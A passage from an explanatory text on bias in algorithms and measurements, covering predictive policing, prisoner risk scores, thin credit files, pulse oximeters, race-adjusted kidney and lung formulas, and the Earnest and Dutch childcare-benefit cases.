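The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it can't show whether both sent police to the wrong places. It also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so the additional arrests could do little to affect its later predictions. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or discretionary crimes instead. PredPol's founders took part in the study, so it should be replicated, but random assignment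 makes the study much stronger evidence about arrests than the neighborhood comparison.

The software's benefits are also uncertain. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an estimated 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. RAND, a research organization, ran a randomized trial of another system that predicts crime by location in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

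Plainfield, New Jersey, provided a rare chance to check PredPol's accuracy, because its police almost never followed the predictions and so could not have deterred the predicted crimes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crimes reported in the same place during the same shift. Only 0.6% of robbery or aggravated assault predictions were correct, and 0.1% of burglary predictions.

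These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It issued about 80 predictions a day in a city that had about one crime a day of the predicted types, so nearly all the predictions had to be wrong. If each of the 336 such crimes had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. That is still a poor result for a system meant to direct officers to crimes, especially as each shift lasted more than 11 hours.

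Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, but did not buy the code that predicted crimes, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). SoundThinking had already bought a competitor, HunchLab, whose creator had tried to limit feedback by evening out the number of predictions each neighborhood received.

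### Predictions about individuals

The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List scored individuals for their risk of shooting someone or being shot. In late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing crimes. He was one of about 400 people on an early version of the list, which relied on arrest data and location.

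The Chicago Sun-Times obtained the database in 2017 and reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no violent record. The percentage alone doesn't show that the scores were wrong, which would require comparing them with who was later involved in shootings. But the list combined possible victims with possible offenders, and a person at risk of being shot needs something different from a police warning. Chicago's police stopped using the list in November 2019. In the European Union, the AI Act has since February 2025 banned software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime.

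PATTERN, a risk assessment for federal prisoners, affects how soon they can leave prison. The First Step Act of 2018 required the government to create it and review it every year. Most prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programs, and those who stay at minimum or low risk can earn five more. PATTERN scores men and women separately, with one score for the risk of any new arrest and another for the risk of a violent one. The first, called the "general" score, also counts a return to federal prison, for example for breaking a release condition.

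The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people for three years after their release in fiscal year 2019. It calculated their scores retrospectively because the tool, PATTERN, did not come into use until 2020. The table shows the general score for men and counts medium and high risk as flagged.

| Measure | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
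|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested or returned to prison | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% |
| Difference from white men with the same score, in percentage points | – | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 |

The last row, which tests calibration, is the most informative. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be rearrested or returned to prison than white men with the same score, so the score overstated their risk by comparison. This overstatement had grown since earlier reviews. The corresponding gap among women was 7.9 points. The score understated the risk of Native American men.

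These comparisons treat arrests as an accurate measure of offending. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, the score overstates Black men's risk of offending by more than 6.6 points. The score for violent arrests was wrong in the other direction, because Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offense. Some of that difference could come from policing too.

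Violent arrests are probably a better proxy for offending than drug arrests. A robbery or assault has a victim who may call the police, while a drug arrest often starts with an officer deciding to stop or search someone. PredPol's advice to leave out drug crimes was sound for the same reason. But how good the proxy is depends on what counts as violent. PATTERN's definition includes weapons offenses, and police often find illegal guns through the same stops and searches that turn up drugs.

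Violence is also harder to predict because it is rarer. Movva argues that so few defendants commit a violent crime before trial that an accurate system would predict that none will. Federal prisoners are a higher-risk group and were followed for longer, and 18.9% of the men were arrested for a violent offense within three years. Even so, only 32% of the men flagged by the violence score were arrested for a violent offense, while 68% of those flagged by the general score were rearrested or returned to prison. Whether a 32% risk is high enough to withhold credits is a value judgment, as with any threshold.

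Another option is to predict new convictions, which would exclude arrests that prosecutors drop or courts reject. It would still leave out offenses that the police never found, so it could remove only part of the bias. In September 2023, the Federal Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the necessary data, but the 2024 review gave no completion date. As of January 2026, the bureau still listed that review as the latest for PATTERN, although the law requires a new one every year.

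## Data that describe some groups less accurately

A system can predict the right outcome and still serve a group badly if its data about that group are less accurate. It makes sense for a lender to predict defaults, because they cost it money. But the lender has little information about an applicant whose only credit history is one card held for a year.

Measurements can be inaccurate because of noise or systematic error. Noise makes them too high for some people and too low for others, so the errors roughly cancel out across a group. Systematic error pushes a whole group's measurements in one direction. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time is noisy, while one that always adds two kilograms has a systematic error. Averaging ten weighings would remove most of the noise but not the two extra kilograms.

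### How noise pulls applicants toward the average

Suppose a lender rates ability to repay on a scale where groups A and B both average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. It lends to anyone it estimates at 60 or above. People in group A have long credit histories, so their records are typically off by only 5 points, compared with 10 for group B.

The best estimate of a person's ability lies between what their record shows and the average for their group. The noisier the record, the closer the estimate should be to the average. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise*, build their model of mortgage lending on this principle. With a single record *s* and a group average μ, the estimate is

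*ws* + (1 − *w*)μ, where *w* = *V*/(*V* + *N*).

*V* is the variance of true ability within the group and *N* is the variance of the noise. For group A, *w* is 100/(100 + 25), or 80%. For group B, it is 100/(100 + 100), or 50%. The table compares two applicants whose true ability is 65 and whose records happen to be exactly right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's record | 65 | 65 |
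| Group average | 50 | 50 |
| Weight on the record | 80% | 50% |
| Lender's estimate | 62 | 57.5 |
| Decision | approved | refused |
| Share of the whole group approved | 13% | 8% |

If ability and noise both follow a bell curve, 16% of each group have a true ability of 60 or above, yet the lender approves far fewer people from group B. Its estimates are calibrated for both groups, so they would pass a calibration check. The lender can produce this gap without knowing anyone's race, just by rating people with short credit files closer to the average for short files.

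Noise can raise a group's approval rate as well as lower it. With a threshold of 40, the lender would approve 92% of group B and 87% of group A, because noise also makes the weakest applicants harder to identify. Noise harms strong applicants most when lenders are selective.

Now suppose that group B's records have no noise but are all 10 points too low. The applicant with a true ability of 65 would appear to have an ability of 55. A lender that discovered the error could add 10 points to every record in the group. It could not correct noise this way, because it would not know which records were too low and which were too high.

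### Thin credit files

A "thin" credit file contains few accounts or only a short history. Blattner and Nelson studied how much such files matter, using the credit bureau TransUnion's records of 50 million anonymized consumers from 2009 to 2017. They linked these to property records and marketing data, and estimated each person's race or ethnicity from name and address. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

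Refused applicants had no mortgage to default on, but nearly all had other debts. The researchers therefore checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default, though the two were closely related among people who got a mortgage.

They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

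The model could have caused this gap in two ways. Lenders are not allowed to use race in a credit score, so one formula has to cover every group, even though the same record might mean different things for different groups. Minority applicants also make up a smaller share of the training data, so the formula might mainly fit everyone else. Blattner and Nelson tested both explanations by training their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight changed the gap much.

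The remaining explanation was the data. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before, another group in which minority applicants were overrepresented. Such differences explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap, depending on the groups compared.

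The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no record of default. Their first default may be harder to predict because their incomes are less stable, in which case even perfect records would not close the gap. Some of their missed payments may also never reach the credit bureaus, but adding data on payday loans did not help.

Noise can also look like systematic error. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, noise alone made people with the same credit score default at different rates depending on their group, provided that the groups' underlying risks differed. Earlier research had found the same pattern, and many readers took it to mean that scores were too high or too low for some groups.

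Mortgage lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. In a model of the mortgage market, making credit scores as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from approving applicants who were good risks but had been refused.

Low-income applicants would gain only 0.8 points, partly because lenders with better data would also identify some applicants they now approve by mistake. All these figures depend on simplifying assumptions, such as perfect competition between lenders, and on evidence from refinancing in lower-income neighborhoods. They are therefore stronger evidence that noise matters than of the exact size of its effect.

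Thin credit files can also create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing, because a person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines light through the skin and measures how much the body absorbs. Melanin also absorbs some of that light, and some oximeters read too high on darker skin. A blood sample from an artery gives a more reliable measurement, but taking one is slow and invasive.

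Researchers first reported the problem with pulse oximeters nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from hospital patients who were receiving extra oxygen. Their two cohorts included 1,326 Black and 8,675 White patients, according to Physician's Weekly (2021).

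A pulse oximeter reading between 92% and 96% would not normally alarm a doctor. At Michigan, the true blood oxygen level was below 88% in 12% of such readings for Black patients and 4% for White patients. In the second cohort, from several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6% (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020).

*Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found systematic error in oximeters, which overestimated oxygen by an average of 4.3 percentage points in Black children and 3.5 points in White children, with the same spread of errors. Although the averages differed by only 0.8 points, low oxygen that the oximeter missed was much more common in Black children (9.6% against 5.8%). *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022) found more systematic error and more noise in readings for Black adults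 in veterans' hospitals.

The size of the error probably depends on the oximeter. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (2022), a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, criticized nearly all the recent hospital studies for pooling devices from different makers. The effect on patients' health is less certain than the error. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, concluded that low oxygen that oximeters miss is likely more common in Black patients, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions about differences in harm.

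Doctors use oximeter readings to decide who needs urgent care and how much oxygen to give. Suppose a hospital gives oxygen whenever the reading is below 92%. A patient whose true level is 89% will get it if the oximeter reads 2 points too high, but not if it reads 4 points too high.

Software that estimates how ill a patient is often uses the same reading as an input. Developers may also use the reading to define what the software predicts, such as whether a patient's reading will fall below 90%. Comparing predictions with outcomes would then miss the error, as it did for the care-management score.

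Sleep clinics use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops. Under one common rule, a breathing disturbance counts only if the oxygen reading drops by 4%. In two large studies, the share of disturbances that met this rule was 20% and 21% lower in Black participants than in White participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). A measure based on heart rate showed no comparable difference.

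Laboratory research has found that some oximeters overestimate oxygen levels more when those levels are low in people with dark skin. A constant error would cancel out when a clinic subtracts one reading from another, but an error that grows as oxygen falls makes the drop look smaller. If the error grows from 1 point to 4, a true drop from 94% to 88% will appear as a drop from 95% to 92%, which is too small to meet the clinic's cutoff.

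### Missed disease in chest X-rays

It is harder to tell whether medical images themselves describe some groups less accurately. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested image-recognition models on three large X-ray collections and a fourth that combined several sources. The models consistently missed disease more often in under-served patients, including women, Black patients and poorer people.

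Newer models, which learn from both images and text, still have these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports substantial differences by age, sex and race, and larger ones for combinations of these. The rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

The same study found that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. Noisier images would probably increase both errors, so this pattern suggests that the model labels patients healthy more readily in some groups than in others. Different base rates can cause this without any fault in the data, as they did for the invented lender with calibrated scores. They may explain much of the gap between age groups, since lung and heart disease are more common in old age.

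Label bias is another possible cause. Developers usually take the labels from radiologists' reports, and radiologists may miss disease more often in one group than in another.

### Changing the model or measuring again

Changing the model can help when the data already contain the necessary information. If an X-ray model labels patients in one group healthy too often, its developers can lower the threshold for reporting disease, which will catch more cases but also cause more false alarms. If the training data include too few examples from a group, developers can give those examples more weight. Neither change would fix labels that are wrong because the radiologists missed a disease. Fixing those would require new labels, for example from follow-up tests.

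Developers can also correct a systematic error if they know its size. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (2023) cites research in which an oximeter reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, while Black patients needed a reading of 95%. But race is a poor guide to the error for an individual patient. In one study of COVID-19 patients whose true oxygen level was 85% to 89%, oximeters overestimated by 5.8 points for Asian patients, 3.9 for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. A higher target also gives unnecessary oxygen to people whose readings were accurate. Ali Azarbarzin, who led the sleep apnea study, called for measurements that are reliable for everyone and did not propose separate thresholds by race.

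Correcting noisy inputs usually requires new measurements. In credit, Blattner and Nelson conclude that better algorithms alone may not be enough and that people with little credit history need more ways to show that they repay their debts. In medicine, manufacturers need to make better oximeters and test them on enough people with dark skin.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned in February 2021 that the accuracy of pulse oximeters may vary with skin tone. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. Manufacturers would collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings and show that accuracy does not differ by skin tone. They could also submit new data for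 devices already on the market, and the FDA intends to review those data within 30 days, according to Undark (2025).

Separate results for each group are important because the usual measure of accuracy, the root-mean-square error, combines noise and systematic error into one number. For the hospitalized children, this error works out to about 6.6 points for Black patients and 6.1 for White patients, which makes the devices look almost equally accurate for both groups. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Philips advertises an error of 1.6 points across skin tones for an FDA-cleared sensor. This figure is promising but doesn't show how the error differs between groups.

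The FDA had not finalized the guidance by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had put the guidance on its second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. The agency's 2013 guidance remains in place until it finalizes the new version, which will not be legally binding.

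## Race, school and income as inputs to a formula

A pulse oximeter's errors on darker skin come from the measurement itself, and the device has no input for race. Other medical tools have used race openly. For about two decades, American laboratories reported better kidney function for a Black patient than for a White patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result.

### The kidney formula

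Doctors express kidney function as the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the number of milliliters of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A rate below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. A patient with a rate of 20 or below can qualify for the transplant waiting list. Measuring the rate directly requires an injected tracer and several timed urine samples, so laboratories normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail.

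In American studies, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The formulas' developers therefore multiplied Black patients' results to bring them into line. The increase was 21.2% in the 1999 formula and 15.9% in its 2009 successor, according to Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. The 2009 formula is

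141 × min(*S*/κ, 1)^α × max(*S*/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black),

where *S* is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. In anyone with failing kidneys, *S* is larger than κ, so the term with α equals 1 and has no effect.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5, the formula divides the level by 0.9 to get 3.89, then comes to 141 × 0.194 × 0.656, or 17.9. If his record lists him as Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 20.8. At 20.8 he can't qualify for the transplant list, though a White man of the same age with the same blood test can.

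The multiplier would be justified if the Black patient's kidneys worked better. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues checked this in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021), using data from 311 Black adults with kidney disease whose kidney function researchers had also measured directly. The table shows averages for three ranges of measured function.

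| Measured range | Measured | Estimate with multiplier | Estimate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to under 20 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| 30 to under 35 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 31.4 |
| 40 to under 45 | 42.6 | 42.9 | 37.0 |

The multiplier made the estimate almost exact for people with milder disease and much too high for those close to needing a transplant. Only 20 people were in the lowest range, but the result was similar for measured rates between 20 and 25.

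Zelnick and colleagues then used years of blood tests from 1,616 Black patients to work out when each would have fallen below 20. During the study, 462 patients fell below 20 with the multiplier and 589 without it. The median time to reach the threshold was 1.9 years longer with the multiplier (13.9 years versus 12.0). These are calculated dates, not actual listings, and some of these patients might have joined the list late for other reasons.

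A delay matters because patients gain priority the longer they wait. Patients not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time only when their estimate reaches 20. The average wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

### Replacing the formula and correcting the waiting list

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function over ten months, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. It recommended a new formula, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives as

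142 × min(*S*/κ, 1)^α × max(*S*/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age) × 1.012 (if female),

with α now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Its developers did not simply delete the multiplier. They fitted the whole formula again to data from everyone, so its estimates generally lie between the two old ones. The 60-year-old man now gets 19.2 whatever his race, which puts a Black patient below the transplant threshold and makes a White patient look slightly healthier than before.

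The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned formulas that include race, effective July 2022. The ban had little immediate effect on the number of Black patients added to the transplant list. Programs added 6,605 in the six months before the ban and 6,629 in the six months after, according to HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available*.

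Changing the formula also could not restore the waiting time patients had already lost. In January 2023 the network gave programs a year to search their lists for Black patients who should have qualified earlier. Under OPTN (2025), a patient gets credit if old records include an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment.

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) summarizes a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues that compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the change. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly. Of the patients who received credit, 7,484 got a kidney during the study, although some would have got one anyway.

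A kidney given to one patient can't go to another, so the credits could have reduced transplants for other candidates. The study found no significant change in these candidates' transplant rate, with an estimated rise of 0.6 per 1,000. But they outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so even if every additional kidney for Black candidates would otherwise have gone to them, their rate would have dropped by only about 2.4 per 1,000. The result is reassuring, though a drop that small would be hard to detect.

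Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some had no earlier test because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had been tested, but their transplant program couldn't find the results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one center received credit, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. The correction therefore works best for people who already had regular medical care.

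It also depends on recorded race, as the old formula did. A Black patient whom a hospital has registered as White gets no credit. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a proposal that programs write down how they confirm each candidate's race and which old records they search.

### The case against removing race

Williams, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, argues that the old multiplier was sound because its developers derived it from measured kidney function rather than a theory about Black bodies. Williams cites evidence that the difference in creatinine, which critics often call a myth, is real on average in the United States, and that greater muscle mass could explain much of it. But race is a crude substitute for muscle mass, and the American multiplier did not suit Black patients in several African countries.

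Williams's strongest evidence is about accuracy. The 2009 formula overestimated kidney function by an average of 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others, so the error is about as large as before for Black patients and larger for everyone else. He would prefer separate formulas for Black patients and others.

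The change could put some patients who are not Black at a disadvantage. For a 60-year-old White man with a creatinine level of 1.3, the estimate rises from 59.3 to 62.9, so he would no longer be diagnosed with chronic kidney disease unless another test showed kidney damage. According to a projection that Williams cites, 5.51 million adults who are not Black would lose the diagnosis and 434,000 Black adults would gain it.

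These numbers count changed diagnoses, not people who went without treatment or became sicker. A man whose result moves from 59 to 63 probably loses much less than one who waits two extra years for a kidney. But a doctor may monitor him less closely or start treatment later, and such small losses could add up across millions of people.

The new formula can also make some Black patients ineligible for drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. At one diabetes clinic, it raised the share of Black patients ineligible for metformin, a common diabetes drug, from 8.02% to 8.36%, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*. Many drug doses depend on a 1976 formula that never included race. In June 2026, a coalition of pharmacy organizations called for replacing it with the 2021 formula (National Kidney Foundation, 2026).

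The dispute would matter less if doctors used a better measurement, such as cystatin C, a blood protein that also indicates kidney function. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes research in which race did not affect the accuracy of formulas based on cystatin C. An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, likewise found no evidence of ethnic differences in accuracy for formulas that include the protein. It also found that dropping the old multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people.

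But cystatin C does not fully solve the problem. In the study by Zelnick and colleagues, a formula based on cystatin C alone overestimated Black patients' kidney function by 5.6 points, more than the formula with the race multiplier did, and would not have brought them to the transplant threshold any sooner.

### Lung function tests

Breathing tests raised the same problem. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the laboratory compares the volume of air with that expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Older formulas multiplied the expected volume by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. Formulas published in 2012 instead used separate expected values for each racial group.

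In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended one set of expected values for everyone. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that these values are a weighted average of the older race-specific ones. Race no longer determines which formula a laboratory uses, but the average still depends on each group's weight.

Suppose the expected volume was 4.0 liters for a White man and 3.52 liters for a Black man of the same age and height, and is now 3.7 liters for both. By a traditional rule of thumb, a measured volume below 80% of the expected volume is abnormal.

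| Patient | Volume | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.9 liters | 82%, normal | 78%, abnormal |
| White man | 3.1 liters | 78%, abnormal | 84%, normal |

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that race-neutral reference values raised the number of Black people classified as having a restrictive pattern, in which the lungs hold too little air, by nearly 40%. An abnormal result can lead to earlier treatment or a disability benefit. It can also keep someone from working as a firefighter, raise insurance premiums or affect decisions about chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, as *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains.

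The Black man in the example might therefore gain a benefit and lose a job offer because of the same change, while the White man might lose a benefit. The 40% figure counts new classifications, not the people who gained or lost benefits or job offers.

### Why deleting race leaves its traces

Creatinine, age and sex reveal little about a person's race, so taking race out of the kidney formula largely removed its influence. But a lender's model may have hundreds of inputs, many of which differ by race. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of postal codes, which look neutral but may be correlated with nationality or ethnicity.

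Suppose loan officers used to take 10 points off the rating of every applicant from group B, for no good reason. The lender now trains a model to reproduce their ratings, without including group membership in its inputs. The groups are the same size and equally creditworthy, but 80% of group B live in Northside, compared with 20% of group A.

Four in five Northside applicants belong to group B, so the officers' ratings there were 8 points too low on average, compared with 2 points elsewhere. The model reproduces these averages, so members of group B lose an average of 6.8 points and members of group A lose 3.2, a gap of 3.6. The model also penalizes members of group A who live in Northside, whom the officers had treated fairly.

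The formula could also use two more inputs with the same 80% and 20% split, such as type of college and type of job. This example assumes that within each group the three facts are unrelated to one another and to creditworthiness.

| Inputs in the model | Chance that someone with every listed trait is in group B | Remaining gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood | 80% | 3.6 points |
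| Neighborhood and college | 94% | 5.3 points |
| Neighborhood, college and job | 98% | 6.6 points |

No single input reliably identifies who belongs to the group, but the three together nearly do. Training reproduces much of the old penalty, even if no developer intends it, because doing so brings the model's results closer to the officers' ratings. In real data, a person's neighborhood and school carry some of the same information, so each new input adds less than it does in this example, but lenders may also have far more than three inputs.

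If the officers' ratings, which the model was trained to predict, had been fair, the model would have given these three inputs no weight, however well they revealed a person's group. Deleting race is least effective when the recorded target already contains discrimination, as past decisions or arrests may.

Deleting every input related to race would not work well either. Income differs between racial groups, but it also helps predict whether a person can afford a loan. Developers have to check how much each input helps predict the true outcome and how it changes the gap between groups. To measure that gap, they need data on race, even if the finished model doesn't use it.

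### Earnest and the default rate of a college

Earnest is a private American lender that issues and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending software and staff. The state Attorney General's Office set out the allegations in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation. No court decided whether the allegations were true, because the agreement replaced a lawsuit.

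One allegation concerned the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it in its refinancing score until September 2017, and a higher score led to a better interest rate. Two nurses with the same salary, debts and payment record could get different scores because they had attended colleges with different default rates.

The Attorney General alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to face a penalty in both approvals and loan terms. The agreement does not give the size of the gap or show how well the default rate predicted repayment, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the input did, though it explains clearly how such harm could arise. Upstart, another online lender, has also used data on applicants' education.

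Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the score, and they might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest then designed the model for its new student loans at least partly to replicate those decisions. If the decisions were biased, a model could learn the bias from them without using race, as in the example of the invented loan officers above.

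A separate rule automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. It applied before they could submit a full application, so Earnest never assessed whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin. The rule did not use machine learning, and a test of the scoring model alone would have missed it because the applicants it excluded never reached that stage.

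Some refused applicants also could not have found out that their college had counted against them. Employees chose the reasons for a refusal from a menu. Some versions of the menu left out education inputs that the models used, so employees picked another reason when the real one was missing.

The settlement bars Earnest from using the default rate or a college's rank in any model, and from automatically refusing all applicants without a green card. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says Earnest "will" stop using the default rate and the green-card rule. But according to the agreement, Earnest had stopped using the default rate in 2017 and the green-card rule in June 2023, so the ban on these two practices mainly prevents Earnest from resuming them.

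The other requirements may change more. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest must now test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and after events such as a model update. It must also keep records of each model's data and results, give applicants specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and report to the state each year.

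### Nationality and low income in the Dutch benefits model

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, the country's childcare benefit pays part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 households. Over several years, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that many could not afford. Many accounts of the scandal blame an algorithm. Merel Koning of Amnesty International called it a "xenophobic algorithm based on racial profiling" (quoted in DutchNews.nl, 2021).

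The model was used more narrowly than such accounts suggest. From April 2013 to November 2019, it selected new applications and changes to existing ones for staff to check by hand, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Each month it scored every pending childcare and rent benefit application from 0 to 1 for risk of error, and the average score was 0.05. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications first, and the number they checked depended on how many people were available.

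The tax authority's staff trained the model on applications they had already checked. They later added applications the model had selected, which could have reinforced earlier patterns of suspicion, although they also included some chosen at random. The inputs for childcare included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance from home to the childcare provider.

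Another input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The developers included it partly because of a benefit fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had noticed more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, some of whom found the forms difficult. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality were scored as Dutch.

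The data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, because less intrusive methods were available. It also objected to old records of second nationalities, which the tax authority should have removed in 2014 but still held for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). Those records were a separate violation, since a second nationality did not affect a Dutch citizen's score in the model. The total fine was €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

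The 1,000 highest scores from the childcare model went disproportionately to single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000. The ministry attributed part of this to the benefit system, which pays the most to people with low incomes, but it could not rule out bias in the model. Officials presented these results in late 2019, a year after removing nationality from the model. If the scores were recent, the model was still selecting many people without Dutch nationality based on its remaining inputs.

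The model also predicted errors rather than fraud. Even if its predictions had been perfectly accurate, the tax authority could not have used them to distinguish parents who had misunderstood a form and needed help from parents who had lied on it and needed to be investigated.

The people who checked the applications did not know the score or why they had received the case. They asked parents for documents. If a parent did not send the documents or the tax authority lost them, the authority could wrongly cut the benefit. A new applicant might wait months for any payment.

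Officials then applied the law so strictly that a minor error could force a family to repay a large sum. Choosing cases at random would have spread the burden more evenly, but the selected families would still have faced the same rules. The model helped determine which families came under scrutiny, but the rules and the officials who enforced them caused most of the damage.

Officials also discriminated outside the model. An audit found that the tax authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance" in its fraud work, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A parliamentary report found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

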